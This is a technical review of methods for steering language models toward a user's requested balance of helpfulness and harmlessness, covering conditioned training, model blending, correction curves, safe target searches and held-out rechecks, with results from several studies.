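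None of these experiments used language models, but the same thing could plausibly happen with them. Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the next word, and the requested scores help only if the rest of the text doesn't already make that word predictable. Once a response has begun with an apology and a refusal, the scores barely help predict the rest. They matter mainly for the first few words, so a model can predict most of the training data well while hardly using them.

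The results also depend on which targets the test includes. On one dataset for the running task, Tanaka and colleagues measured an average error of 1.8 points for their network, while Yang and Zhang measured a typical error of about 50 for the same design. The two papers' error measures differ too little to explain this gap. Tanaka and colleagues left out targets beyond the lowest and highest 5% of the returns in the training data, while Yang and Zhang tested the benchmark's full range, including rewards that few or none of the recorded attempts had earned.

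## Which requests the training has covered

A conditioned model learns to follow requests by training on ones its developer chooses. In reinforcement learning, each training step draws a request at random and rewards the response according to that request. If "90% harmless, 10% helpful" is rarely drawn, the model gets little feedback on it. Some requests also take more training than others. A model can therefore follow requests closely in one part of the range and barely change its responses in another.

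### How developers draw the requests

Developers often draw the weights from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces weights that add up to 1. Its parameters determine whether most draws fall near equal weights or near the extremes. Lee and colleagues compared three versions of this distribution for two qualities. The percentages in the table are calculated from the distribution's formula.

| Parameters | Requests with 40–60% on each quality | Requests with at least 90% on one quality |
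|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), centre-heavy | 47% | 0.2% |
| (1, 1), uniform | 20% | 20% |
| (0.5, 0.5), edge-heavy | 13% | 41% |

With centre-heavy sampling, only about 50 out of 30,000 training prompts would give one quality 90% or more of the weight. This was nevertheless the best of the three versions for harmlessness and helpfulness, though it was the worst for humour and helpfulness. In that second case the Pareto front collapsed, and edge-heavy sampling was needed to spread it out again.

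One possible reason is that the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers conflict more. They ordered only 26% of response pairs the same way, compared with 38% for humour and helpfulness and about 50% expected for two unrelated scorers. If two scorers nearly always disagree, moving the weight on one from 45% to 55% can change which response gets the higher combined score, so the model may learn most of what it needs from balanced requests. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they attribute the trouble with humour to its overlap with helpfulness.

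A longer training run wouldn't necessarily help the neglected requests, because the usual objective is the average reward over all the requests drawn. Suppose that hard requests make up 10% of the draws. A change to the model that raises the weighted score by 0.1 on the easy requests and lowers it by 0.1 on the hard ones raises the average by 0.08, so training favours it. In general, the average rises by

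(1 − 2ε) × Δ,

where ε is the share of hard requests and Δ is the size of the change. Training on the average can therefore sacrifice the hard requests whenever they make up less than half of the draws.

A developer could tune the distribution by trial and error, but the best choice varies. Lee and colleagues report that the developers of MO-ODPO, an earlier method, got their best results with a parameter of 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another, and that changing it had opposite effects on the two.

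### An adversary that chooses the requests

MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, adjusts the distribution during training. Users write their weights as percentages, and a fixed text after the percentages describes each quality. An *adversary*, here a short calculation and not another language model, steers the draws towards the requests with the lowest scores. Each round has four steps:

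1. Draw eight prompts and a weighting for each, and have the model respond.
2. Score the responses for each quality, and convert each score into an approximate rank among the eight. This stops a scorer with larger numbers from dominating. Then combine the ranks, using the weights in the request.
3. Change the distribution's parameters so that weightings with low combined ranks become more likely.
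4. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution, and train the model on the weighted sum of its raw rewards.

The adversary samples from a range of weightings instead of picking the worst one, because training could otherwise jump abruptly from one requested weighting to another as the model improved.

On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, the researchers tested eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO's lowest weighted score across these weightings was 0.76. The best of the other methods, Bone Soups, had a lowest score of 0.41, and Rewards-in-Context had a lowest score of 0.02. For humour and helpfulness, the lowest scores were 1.08 for MAESTRO and 0.67 for Bone Soups. MAESTRO also had the outermost Pareto front for both pairs of qualities on HH-RLHF, the crowdworker data from Bai and colleagues.

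These methods differ in many ways besides their choice of requests. A fairer test of the adversary, also on HH-RLHF, replaced it with each of the three fixed distributions and kept the rest of MAESTRO the same. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the adversary covered about the same range as centre-heavy sampling, with a better trade-off at every point. A developer who cares only about those two goals could therefore have done fairly well without the adversary, but only by happening to choose centre-heavy sampling. The adversary's advantage was much larger for humour and helpfulness, where none of the fixed distributions covered the whole front.

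The model also seems to have learned what percentages mean in general. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it traced most of a front for humour and helpfulness when the researchers changed only the text of the request. Its results covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. Removing the descriptions of the qualities narrowed the front at the extremes, so the percentages alone weren't enough there.

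Some evidence suggests that the model had not fully learned to tell requests apart. Behaviour that stays the same across requests receives each reward with an average weight of about one half, so a KL penalty of ordinary strength restrains it twice as much, relative to each reward, as it would in a model trained on that reward alone. Halving the penalty improved the fronts, as expected if much of the behaviour were still common to all requests. But the researchers also let the model move further from its starting point in those runs, which may explain part of the improvement.

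MAESTRO maximises weighted reward and has no target scores to match. Its results show that users with different priorities get responses that suit them better, but a tester can't judge calibration from these results.

A weighted score can also be low even when the model has had enough practice. In the earlier example with policies A (0.9, 0.3) and C (0.3, 0.9), the best possible weighted sum is 0.9 when all the weight is on one quality, but 0.6 when the weights are equal. Even a perfect model would score lowest on the balanced request, so an adversary that looks for low scores might keep sending it balanced requests. The developer could avoid this by comparing each score with the best achievable one, but would have to know what that is.

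### A penalty for missing the requested numbers

Multi-Objective Control, which He and colleagues published in April 2026, does compare results with requests. It draws from eleven fixed weightings, in steps of 0.1, and writes the weights into the prompt. Like MAESTRO, it rewards a high weighted score, but it also subtracts a penalty based on

max(0, D − 0.1),

where D is the mean squared difference between the average scores and the requested weights. The method keeps adjusting the balance between reward and penalty, looking for a change to the model that improves both.

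He and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated fisherman, who spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood. Each activity succeeds half the time, so the fisherman brings home 100 items on average, however he divides his time. The Pareto front is the straight line wood + fish = 100, and a weight of 0.3 on wood corresponds to 30 pieces of wood and 70 fish. A single conditioned agent came close to the requested mix for weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Agents that maximised a weighted sum tended to collect mostly one item, as expected on a straight front.

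Treating weights as shares of the result makes sense here because both items are counted in the same units and take the same effort. It works less well if fishing always succeeds. The fisherman can then bring home about 67 of each item by spending two thirds of the time on wood, so a request for 50 of each would be below what is possible.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, it is hard to justify. He and colleagues first rescale each reward:

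rescaled score = (reward − running mean) / (2 × running standard deviation) + 1.

An average response therefore scores 1, and a score of 0.5 is one standard deviation below average. The penalty treats a request for (0.5, 0.5) as a request for responses that are worse than average on both qualities. If the model gives average responses instead, D is 0.25, and the penalty pushes both scores down while the reward pushes them up.

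The model also cannot match all eleven requests. The requested weights average 0.5 for each quality, but the rescaled scores average about 1 once the running mean has settled. The formula therefore makes any model overshoot by about 0.5 on average.

He and colleagues describe D as an approximation of a measure that compares only directions. Under that measure, (0.9, 0.9) would match (0.5, 0.5) perfectly because both are balanced. Such a measure is surely closer to what a user with equal priorities wants. The weights are reasonable as directions, but the penalty uses them as scores.

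Their measure of controllability uses only the order of the directions, so it can't detect the overshoot. By that measure and several others, Multi-Objective Control did better than Rewards-in-Context:

| Measure | Multi-Objective Control | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.22 | 9.26 |
| Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.69 |
| Average distance between results, harmlessness and helpfulness | 1.60 | 1.36 |
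| Rank correlation, humour and helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Average rank correlation with three qualities | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Multi-Objective Control's ordering was perfect with two qualities, but with three, the correlation was 0.83 for harmlessness and only 0.51 for helpfulness.

The model also ordered its results perfectly on four sets of weightings that training had not included, whereas Rewards-in-Context made mistakes on several of them. But the training weights were only 0.1 apart, so every new weight was within 0.05 of one used in training. This is good evidence that the model doesn't fail between its training weights, but little evidence of how a model trained on only a few widely spaced weights would perform.

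Despite its odd scale, the penalty seems to be useful. When He and colleagues retrained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.56. Training on the penalty alone gave a correlation of 0.02, which is no control, and much worse responses. Apparently the penalty helps the model distinguish between requests while the reward improves the responses. However, each variant appears to have been trained only once.

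### Blending separately trained models

Instead of conditioning one model, a developer can train a few models at different weights, then use the one nearest the requested weight or blend its two neighbours. Tsoi and Dönmez measured how close this comes to training at the requested weight. They trained versions of Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on helpfulness. For comparison, they also trained a model directly at each of five new weights, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

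They blended neighbouring models as follows:

blended parameters = (1 − λ) × lower neighbour + λ × upper neighbour.

Here λ is how far the new weight lies between its neighbours, and it was always halfway. The researchers also tried picking the nearest of only three models, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. They scored the responses with the Beaver models, the helpfulness and harm scorers from *Safe RLHF*. The table gives the average difference from the directly trained model, in the scorers' units. It leaves out the weight of 0.5, where one of the three models was directly trained.

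| Method | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Blend of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Blending roughly halved the difference in harmlessness from direct training but barely changed the difference in helpfulness. The researchers could not detect a difference between the blend and direct training in five of ten comparisons, compared with two of ten for the nearest of six options. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the two models behave alike, and at a weight of 0.9 the blend's helpfulness was far from the directly trained model's.

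Picking the nearest model did worst when the requested weight on helpfulness was 0.1. That request was equally close to two models, and ties went to the one with the lower weight. It therefore got the zero-weight model, which the researchers had trained on harmlessness alone with a simpler method. A small difference in weight can mean a large difference in behaviour.

With only one training run per weight, we also don't know how much two models trained directly at the *same* weight would differ. If they typically differed by 1 point, a blend that missed by 1.1 points would be about as good as a second direct training run.

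### Adding scaled preference vectors

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, blend differences between models. They train one model to prefer the more helpful response in each pair and another to prefer the less helpful one. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a *preference vector* for helpfulness. They make one for harmlessness in the same way and add both to the starting model:

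new model = starting model + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector.

The user controls two settings, a and b. They don't have to add up to 1, so a user can raise both. Negative values reverse the effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tried all 25 combinations of the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and both scores changed smoothly in the expected directions.

A setting of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular score. Liang and colleagues chose their default of 1 by trying several values on a validation set, and they say that how best to choose a and b is an open problem. Their main experiments compare the vectors with other methods, but not with models trained directly for each intermediate balance. The smooth changes therefore show that a user can adjust the model gradually, but not whether direct training would give the same result.

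The effect of a setting also depends on which other vectors the developer adds. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, adding a third vector, for psychological support, lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.04 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91, even though the first two settings stayed the same. A developer who adds a vector would therefore have to measure the existing settings again.

### Training the parts together

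When separately trained models are blended, the blend itself has not been trained. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) addresses this with a method called LambdaMix. It leaves the base model unchanged and adds an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters, for each quality. The requested weights determine how much each adapter contributes, and the same weights multiply the rewards in training. Every training response therefore comes from a blend, and training updates both adapters based on the blend's rewards.

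Training covered quite a narrow range of requests, mostly for extreme or exactly equal weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras cycle through four weighting schedules that start equal and run over 500 updates. By their formula, two of the schedules put 99% of the weight on a single quality after fewer than 40 updates. A third stays equal throughout, and the fourth shifts gradually towards one quality.

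Even so, the intermediate settings mostly worked. The researchers tested eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. Raising the weight on a quality lowered its average score only once, for helpfulness. The averages spanned 1.93 points for helpfulness and 1.98 for harmlessness, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for a model that received the weights in its prompt.

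That comparison doesn't show that written weights control a model poorly, because Lee and colleagues got a wide front from them with a learning rate ten times higher. Karouzos and Aletras also built their own version of Multi-Objective Control, and on the nine-billion-parameter Qwen it responded even less than the prompted model. But their version used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one He and colleagues used, so this result is only weak evidence against the original.

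Their most informative experiment separates the two uses of the weights by changing either the blend or the rewards during training while keeping the other at equal weights.

| What varied in training | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Blend and rewards | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Blend only | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Rewards only | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Varying only the control setting or only the reward during training was hardly better than varying neither. To learn a request, a model apparently has to be trained on that control setting with the matching reward.

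Average scores can also move in one direction as the requested weights change, even when the scores for a single prompt don't. For one user's question about manipulative marketing techniques, the harmlessness score went from 10.6 to 5.8 and back up to 7.8 as the weight on helpfulness went from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The response to the balanced request had the lowest harmlessness score of the three.

### Do intermediate settings match direct training?

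A conditioned model at an intermediate setting doesn't reliably match the scores of a model trained directly for that setting, and it can score higher. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness on the nine-billion-parameter model. The better of two models trained only at equal weights scored 5.04 and 7.75, although it was trained on the same number of responses. The straight-line distance between the two results is 0.92 points. A user who wants the highest possible scores would be pleased, but a developer who had published the directly trained model's scores as the expected scores for LambdaMix would have misinformed users.

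The studies used different models and scorers, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.

| Study | Models tested | Main scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness | Comparison with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Reward models based on GPT-2 Large | Front as good as or better than that of separate models |
| He and colleagues | Llama and Qwen, 7–8 billion | Reward models based on GPT-2 Large | Higher hypervolume than five separate models |
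| Tsoi and Dönmez | Alpaca, 7 billion | Beaver | Blends often close, but far off at some weights |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama and Mistral, 3–8 billion | Beaver and GPT-4o | None at intermediate settings in the main experiments |
| Karouzos and Aletras | Qwen and Olmo, 4–27 billion | Beaver | Better on both scores at equal weights |

The comparisons for Lee and colleagues and He and colleagues concern the whole front, not the result at each weight.

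For Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model in the table at 27 billion parameters, ten of the eleven LambdaMix settings gave trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness that none of its other settings beat on both scores. For every result from another method, at least one LambdaMix setting was better. The researchers also asked the model to solve maths problems while following formatting rules. As they raised the weight on accuracy, accuracy rose from 47% to 95% and compliance fell from 98% to 75%, and neither score moved in the wrong direction at any step.

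But size doesn't guarantee a distinct result for every request. When the same model rewrote comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording, both average scores were identical at five of the eleven settings. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that the model was already keeping nearly all the original wording, so different blends may have produced the same rewrites.

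## Finding the cause of a gap and reducing it

Correcting a control setting takes a few test runs, retraining takes days of computing, and switching to a new base model may mean starting again. A developer should find out how much of the gap each remedy could remove before choosing one.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

The tests described so far provide three distances from the target:

- G is the gap, the distance to what the user's request delivers.
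- C is the distance to the nearest result in the control-reachable set.
- B is the distance to the nearest result in the base-reachable set.

The gap then splits as follows:

G = B + (C − B) + (G − C).

B is the *base limit*, C − B is the *training limit*, and G − C is the mapping error. The equation always holds because the added terms cancel.

Suppose the target is (0.80, 0.90), with helpfulness first, and the user writes exactly these numbers in the prompt.

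| Source of the result | Result | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | (0.60, 0.95) | G = 0.206 |
| The best control setting | (0.70, 0.90) | C = 0.100 |
| Selection from the base model's responses | (0.76, 0.90) | B = 0.040 |

The base limit is 0.04, the training limit is 0.06 and the mapping error is 0.106. A better setting would remove the mapping error, which is just over half of the gap, without retraining.

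If 0.90 is a minimum for harmlessness, the extra 0.05 in the first result no longer counts as a miss. G falls to 0.20, and its three parts become 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10. The best setting may also change, so the tester should search for it again. For example, a setting that delivers (0.72, 0.97) is 0.106 from the original target, slightly farther than (0.70, 0.90). When harmlessness is a minimum, it misses by 0.08 and is the better of the two.

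The training limit is negative if the conditioned model gets closer to the target than selection from the base model does. If the best setting delivered (0.78, 0.90), C would be 0.02 and the parts would be 0.04, −0.02 and 0.186. This can happen when good responses were too rare to appear in the base model's samples but became common after training, when the training data contained something new, or because of noise. A clearly negative value means that the base limit overestimates the obstacle to reaching the target, and drawing more responses from the base model may lower it.

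The sampling budget affects only the first two parts. If more draws improved the selected result to (0.79, 0.90), the base limit would fall to 0.01 and the training limit would rise to 0.09, but the mapping error would stay at 0.106. The mapping error can't be negative if the sweep of control settings includes the user's request and all the results come from the same measurements.

The split shows where better results exist but doesn't explain why the model misses them. For example, a model that delivers the same result at every setting has no mapping error, because no other setting is better. Its whole gap counts as base and training limits, even if the fault is that the model ignores the request.

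Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, had already split a user's shortfall into two parts. The *producibility gap* is what the user loses because the model can't produce anything better, and the *steerability gap* is what the user loses by not getting the best output the model can produce. The steerability gap doesn't distinguish a poor request from a model that no request can steer to the right output, so analyzing a conditioned model requires the third part.

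One study measured steerability by generating an image with a model and asking people to reproduce it with the same model in up to five attempts. The model could produce the image, since it had just done so. Across ten image generators, annotators were dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts. The fifth attempt was closer than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A tester can use this idea by requesting a trade-off already found in the sweep, such as (0.70, 0.90). C is then zero, so any gap is mapping error.

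### Reading the pattern of errors

The split applies to one target at a time. The pattern of results over many requests gives further clues about the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Flat response: the results barely change | The model ignores the request, or the settings cover too narrow a range | Try more extreme settings. If the results are still flat, check whether the base model's responses vary in score |
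| Overshoot: the results change too much | The control is too strong for its scale | Try smaller changes, and read some responses for signs of poor writing |
| One quality drags the other | Each setting affects both qualities, or a scorer confuses them | Change one setting at a time, then rescore the responses with an independent scorer |
| Failure only at the extremes | Few training examples there, or no suitable responses | Count the training examples near the target, then select from the base model's responses |

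The same control can produce both flat responses and overshoot. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) discusses steering a model by changing its internal activity. Developers usually find the right strength by trial and error. Too little steering hardly changes the behaviour, and too much makes the responses worse. Overshoot at a high setting may therefore come with a loss of quality that the helpfulness and harmlessness scores were not designed to detect.

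Testing a model at only one balance makes it easy to miss that its behavior barely changes when the requested balance does. Carleton and colleagues compared MAVIS, which guides a model with a separate prediction of each reward, with a model that is given the user's priorities in the prompt. The prompted model matched or beat the best trade-offs from MAVIS in some places, but it responded far less to changes in the priorities. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, a Qwen judge preferred the MAVIS response in only 35.5% of comparisons on a seven-billion-parameter model. A developer who tested only equal weights would therefore have chosen the prompted model, even though it was harder to control.

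If changing one quality also shifts the other, the scorer is the first thing to check, because a scorer that favours long answers can make the two qualities appear to conflict. Failure at the extremes often indicates a limit of the training or the base model, but the control's range may instead be too narrow to include the setting that would work.

### Fitting a correction curve

The easiest way to correct mapping error is to use a curve that converts the score a user wants into the setting that produces it. Jin and colleagues built such curves for personality traits by measuring each trait at 13 steering strengths, with ten responses to each question, and averaging the scores at each strength.

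Noise can make the measured scores fall in places where the true ones rise. The researchers therefore used *isotonic regression*, which finds the closest curve that never falls. Suppose settings 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce scores of 20, 45, 40 and 70. The method replaces the 45 and the 40 with their average, so the fitted scores are 20, 42.5, 42.5 and 70. A user who wants 60 then needs a setting between 3 and 4:

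3 + (60 − 42.5) / (70 − 42.5) = 3.64.

If several settings have the same fitted score, the method picks the lowest. A target of 80 is above the whole curve, so the method reports it as unreachable instead of returning the closest match. This helps because the user learns about the limit before relying on the result.

Each model needs its own curve relating strength to score. For a sycophancy score of 40, the required strength was 0.38 for Llama, 1.11 for Qwen and 0.30 for Gemma. The curve also changes with further training. After the researchers continued to train Qwen's steering component, the strength required for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. The old curve would have given a strength about 70% too high, but they didn't measure how far the resulting score would have been from 60.

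Some misses are much larger than the average errors of 5 to 6 points. Llama, for example, scored 38.3 when asked for a hallucination score of 20. Developers should therefore publish the error at each target along with the average.

With two qualities, fitting a separate curve to each works only if each setting leaves the other quality alone. Suppose a model delivers (0.70, 0.85) and the user wants (0.75, 0.90). The tester changes one setting at a time and finds these effects:

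- Raising the helpfulness setting by 0.10 raises helpfulness by 0.05 and lowers harmlessness by 0.03.
- Raising the harmlessness setting by 0.10 lowers helpfulness by 0.01 and raises harmlessness by 0.04.

Correcting each quality separately suggests raising the helpfulness setting by 0.10 and the harmlessness setting by 0.125. Because of the side effects, this delivers only about (0.74, 0.87). Let x and y be the two changes. Solving both equations together,

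0.5x − 0.1y = 0.05

−0.3x + 0.4y = 0.05,

gives x = 0.147 and y = 0.235, which should deliver the target. The calculation assumes that the effects stay proportional over this distance, so the tester has to measure the new setting and may need to repeat the correction.

### Searching for safe settings

When the effects are less regular, a search over settings can replace the curve. The best evidence comes from robots controlled by a Constrained Decision Transformer, which takes a target reward and a cost limit. Users normally request the highest reward in the training data and set the cost target to their limit.

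Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the cost that such controllers incurred against the cost requested. Some controllers exceeded the requested cost, some stayed far below it, and some did one or the other depending on the target. A fixed safety margin would not correct these errors, because it would make the overly cautious controllers even more cautious.

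But the errors were not erratic. Wachi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the difference between the achieved and requested totals is approximately

(H² / √n) × F(target),

plus a small bias. H is the number of steps in an attempt, n is the number of recorded attempts in the training data, and F is a random function that is typically smooth. Neighbouring targets therefore have similar errors, and a few measurements can predict the results at many untested targets. The assumptions again include near determinism and coverage.

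The researchers use a *Gaussian process* for these predictions. This is a statistical model that gives a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for every possible input, with narrower margins near the inputs already measured. The search leaves the trained controller unchanged and adjusts only the two requested numbers:

1. Start with cautious targets that are known to be safe, such as a cost between 0 and 5 when the limit is 20.
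2. Run the robot 20 times with one pair of targets, and average the reward and the cost.
3. Update one Gaussian process for reward and another for cost.
4. Rule out every pair of targets whose cost might plausibly exceed the limit.
5. Among the remaining pairs, try the most uncertain one that could reveal further safe pairs.
6. When little uncertainty remains, try the pairs with the highest plausible reward.

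"Plausibly" has an exact meaning in step 4. The upper estimate of the cost is the best guess plus α standard deviations, where

α = √(2 log(K × j² × π² / (6Δ))).

Here K is the number of candidate pairs, j is the round number of the search, π is 3.14 and Δ is the tolerated probability of ever trying an unsafe pair. With 100 candidates and a Δ of 5%, α is 4.0 in the first round and 5.3 in the twentieth. The margin has to widen because each round is another chance to make a mistake.

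The researchers tested the controller on nine simulated tasks, each with cost limits of 20 and 40. It exceeded its limit in three of the 18 combinations with the usual targets and in none with the targets from the search. Each of the five other methods exceeded the limit in at least one task. The table gives the three violations and the results for a hopping robot with a speed limit. Costs in the table are divided by the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation.

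| Task | Limit | Reward and cost, usual targets | Reward and cost, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, circling | 20 | 0.47 and 2.23 | 0.41 and 0.77 |
| Drone, circling | 20 | 0.60 and 1.12 | 0.59 and 0.90 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 40 | 0.72 and 1.10 | 0.70 and 0.54 |
| Hopping robot | 20 | 0.68 and 0.12 | 0.83 and 0.42 |
| Hopping robot | 40 | 0.67 and 0.56 | 0.84 and 0.20 |

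Only the requested numbers changed, so these differences are mapping error. The last row is the clearest case, because the new request improved both reward and safety. For the hopping robot with a limit of 20, the usual request had left most of the permitted cost unused.

The safety guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the search may try a few unsafe targets, because the statistical model can be wrong. In their experiments, they also set to zero a constant that limits how fast the cost can change between neighbouring targets, so their theorem doesn't strictly cover those tests. The guarantee also applies to average cost, not the cost of every run. They also note that finding nearly the best targets for a controller doesn't make it nearly the best controller. The search can therefore remove mapping error but not training limits.

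The same search should work for a conditioned language model that takes two scores, if its results change smoothly with the settings. It would fail at sudden jumps, like those that weights can produce when the front has a dent. A developer can usually test settings in private, where an unsafe response harms nobody, so the cautious start matters less than for a robot. The main benefit would be fewer measurements. If each setting needs 200 responses, a grid of 100 settings needs 20,000 responses, while a search that tries 20 settings needs 4,000.

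### Retraining to get past the training limit

If every control setting misses the target, no correction will help. The model then needs training that improves its results near the target, either with more examples from that range or with direct rewards for meeting the request.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach with the Constrained Decision Transformer. They first extended the earlier coverage theory to pairs of targets. The error bound grows as 1/α, where α is now the share of recorded attempts that meet both the reward and cost targets. If 10% of attempts meet each target and the two are unrelated, only 1% meet both. Requesting a high reward and a low cost is therefore unreliable when few recorded attempts achieve both.

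Their method, RCDT, changes the training in three ways:

- **Weighted examples.** Attempts with high reward and low cost count for more. An attempt exactly at a reference cost gets half the weight that it would get with the same reward and a cost far below the reference.
- **Value guidance.** A second network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and training favours the better actions.
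- **A cost penalty.** Training penalises the expected cost, and the penalty grows while that cost is above a reference level and shrinks while it is below.

RCDT and the original controller were compared on 34 tasks. Each controller ran at three cost limits without retraining. Its cost at each limit was divided by that limit, and the three results were averaged.

| Tasks | Original: reward and cost | RCDT: reward and cost | Tasks over the limit, original and RCDT |
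|---|---|---|---|
| 17 robot tasks in SafetyGym | 0.55 and 1.09 | 0.59 and 0.95 | 8 and 4 |
| 8 robot tasks in BulletSafetyGym | 0.61 and 0.77 | 0.63 and 0.68 | 1 and 1 |
| 9 driving tasks in MetaDrive | 0.40 and 0.95 | 0.69 and 0.71 | 2 and 0 |

RCDT is clearly an improvement, but it still exceeded the limit on five tasks, and in one of them its cost rose from 1.78 to 2.14. Some violations may also not show up in the averages. For example, costs of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5 at the three limits average 0.93, which counts as safe even though the controller broke the strictest limit.

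The penalty pushes cost down whatever the user requests. This suits a user who sets an upper limit, but it could worsen calibration for one who wants a particular level. On a walking task, RCDT's cost was 1% of the limit, which is excellent for a user who wants to stay below that limit but a large miss for one who wants to match it. The paper doesn't report how closely costs followed the requests.

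Better training cannot fully make up for missing data either. When the researchers removed the 40% of attempts with the highest rewards, RCDT's reward on the hopping task fell from 0.80 to 0.46, and the original controller's fell from 0.61 to 0.27.

Wachi and colleagues changed the request without changing the controller, while RCDT changes the controller and keeps the usual request. Their results aren't directly comparable because only one set averages over limits. A developer can use both methods, running the search last because retraining changes the mapping. If a sweep shows mostly mapping error, the developer can use the search alone, which takes much less compute.

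For language models, the equivalent options include collecting more responses near the front, rewarding the model for keeping the steering error small, and using an adversary to choose training requests. For users who require a minimum level of some quality, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that maximises one quality while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. The method learns from pairs of responses without a reward model.

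Training in rounds can also widen the range of results. A MAVIS reward predictor trained only on the base model's responses undervalues promising openings that the base model usually continues badly. Carleton and colleagues therefore retrained it on responses generated under its own guidance, using four rounds for helpfulness and three for harmlessness on a seven-billion-parameter model.

They kept adding rounds until their method's average reward on the test prompts was higher than that of the competing methods. Using the test results to decide when to stop gives their method an advantage in the comparison.

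### When the base model is the limit

If even choosing among many of the base model's responses doesn't reach the target, reweighting the rewards is unlikely to help much. Lu and colleagues adjusted the weights on several rewards during training, which usually improved the results. But with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and their methods helped little. They suspect that the models had no room left to improve after pretraining or were too limited to learn both goals, and they think either problem would be hard to solve with further training of this kind.

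A stronger base model may help. The developer can repeat the selection test on the new model before conditioning it. If selection gives (0.76, 0.90) for the old model and (0.77, 0.90) for the new one, replacing the model is probably not worth the cost. If selection gives (0.85, 0.92) for the new model, the target is well within its range.

Alternatively, the user can change the target. In the running example, they could keep the harmlessness minimum of 0.90 and accept a helpfulness of 0.76, or set separate targets for harmful and benign prompts. Changing the target is the only remedy when the scoring rules make the original impossible to meet, for example when a rubric gives every refusal a low helpfulness score.

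### Rechecking on unseen prompts

A setting chosen by a correction curve or a search may succeed partly by luck, just like the best setting in a sweep. The image experiment by Vafa and colleagues indicates how large the effect of luck can be. They had users' first prompts rewritten without knowledge of the goal image. Trying as many of these rewrites as a user had attempts produced more than half of the user's improvement.

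A setting that passes on one set of questions can also fail on another. Jin and colleagues looked for the strongest setting at which responses still scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. On new questions, the average coherence score fell below 75 for two of the three main traits on Llama and one on Qwen. Only Gemma stayed above 75 on all three.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes a stricter check, which tests the finished model on prompts held out from training. The model passes only if a cautious estimate of its average harm is within the limit. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on the base model.

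The same test works for a control setting and a minimum m for harmlessness. The setting passes if

average − k × (standard deviation / √n) ≥ m,

where n is the number of unseen prompts, with one response to each, and k is about 1.65 for 95% confidence. Suppose the minimum is 0.90 and the responses average 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 400 prompts, the cautious estimate is 0.898 and the setting fails. With 1,000 prompts, it is 0.902 and the setting passes.

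This method trains to a stricter limit than the user's, to make passing more likely. A tester can likewise aim for an average of 0.92, which would pass with 400 prompts. If a setting fails, the tester needs new prompts for the next one, because testing many settings on the same prompts will eventually produce a pass by luck.

The recheck should test each kind of prompt separately, since a correction fitted to averages can worsen the results for one kind. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, and the correction moves the average from (0.60, 0.95) to (0.70, 0.90), as in the running example.

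| Prompts | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (0.90, 0.96) | (0.92, 0.98) |
| Harmful | (0.30, 0.94) | (0.48, 0.82) |
| Average | (0.60, 0.95) | (0.70, 0.90) |

Average harmlessness still meets the minimum of 0.90, but nearly all of the extra helpfulness comes from answering harmful prompts, where harmlessness has fallen to 0.82. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation, and correcting the control can introduce it into a model that didn't have it. Stricter training methods don't necessarily prevent it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* penalises a model whenever its expected harm exceeds the limit, but doesn't enforce the limit on every response, on the grounds that doing so would make training too sensitive to the worst responses.

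If one group of prompts fails, the developer can fit a separate correction for it, provided that the system can recognise such prompts in use. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) trains a small add-on that chooses the weights for each prompt. The paper proves that this can outperform fixed weights. But the add-on learns which balance is appropriate, and that may differ from the one the user requested. A tester would still have to compare its results with the user's target.
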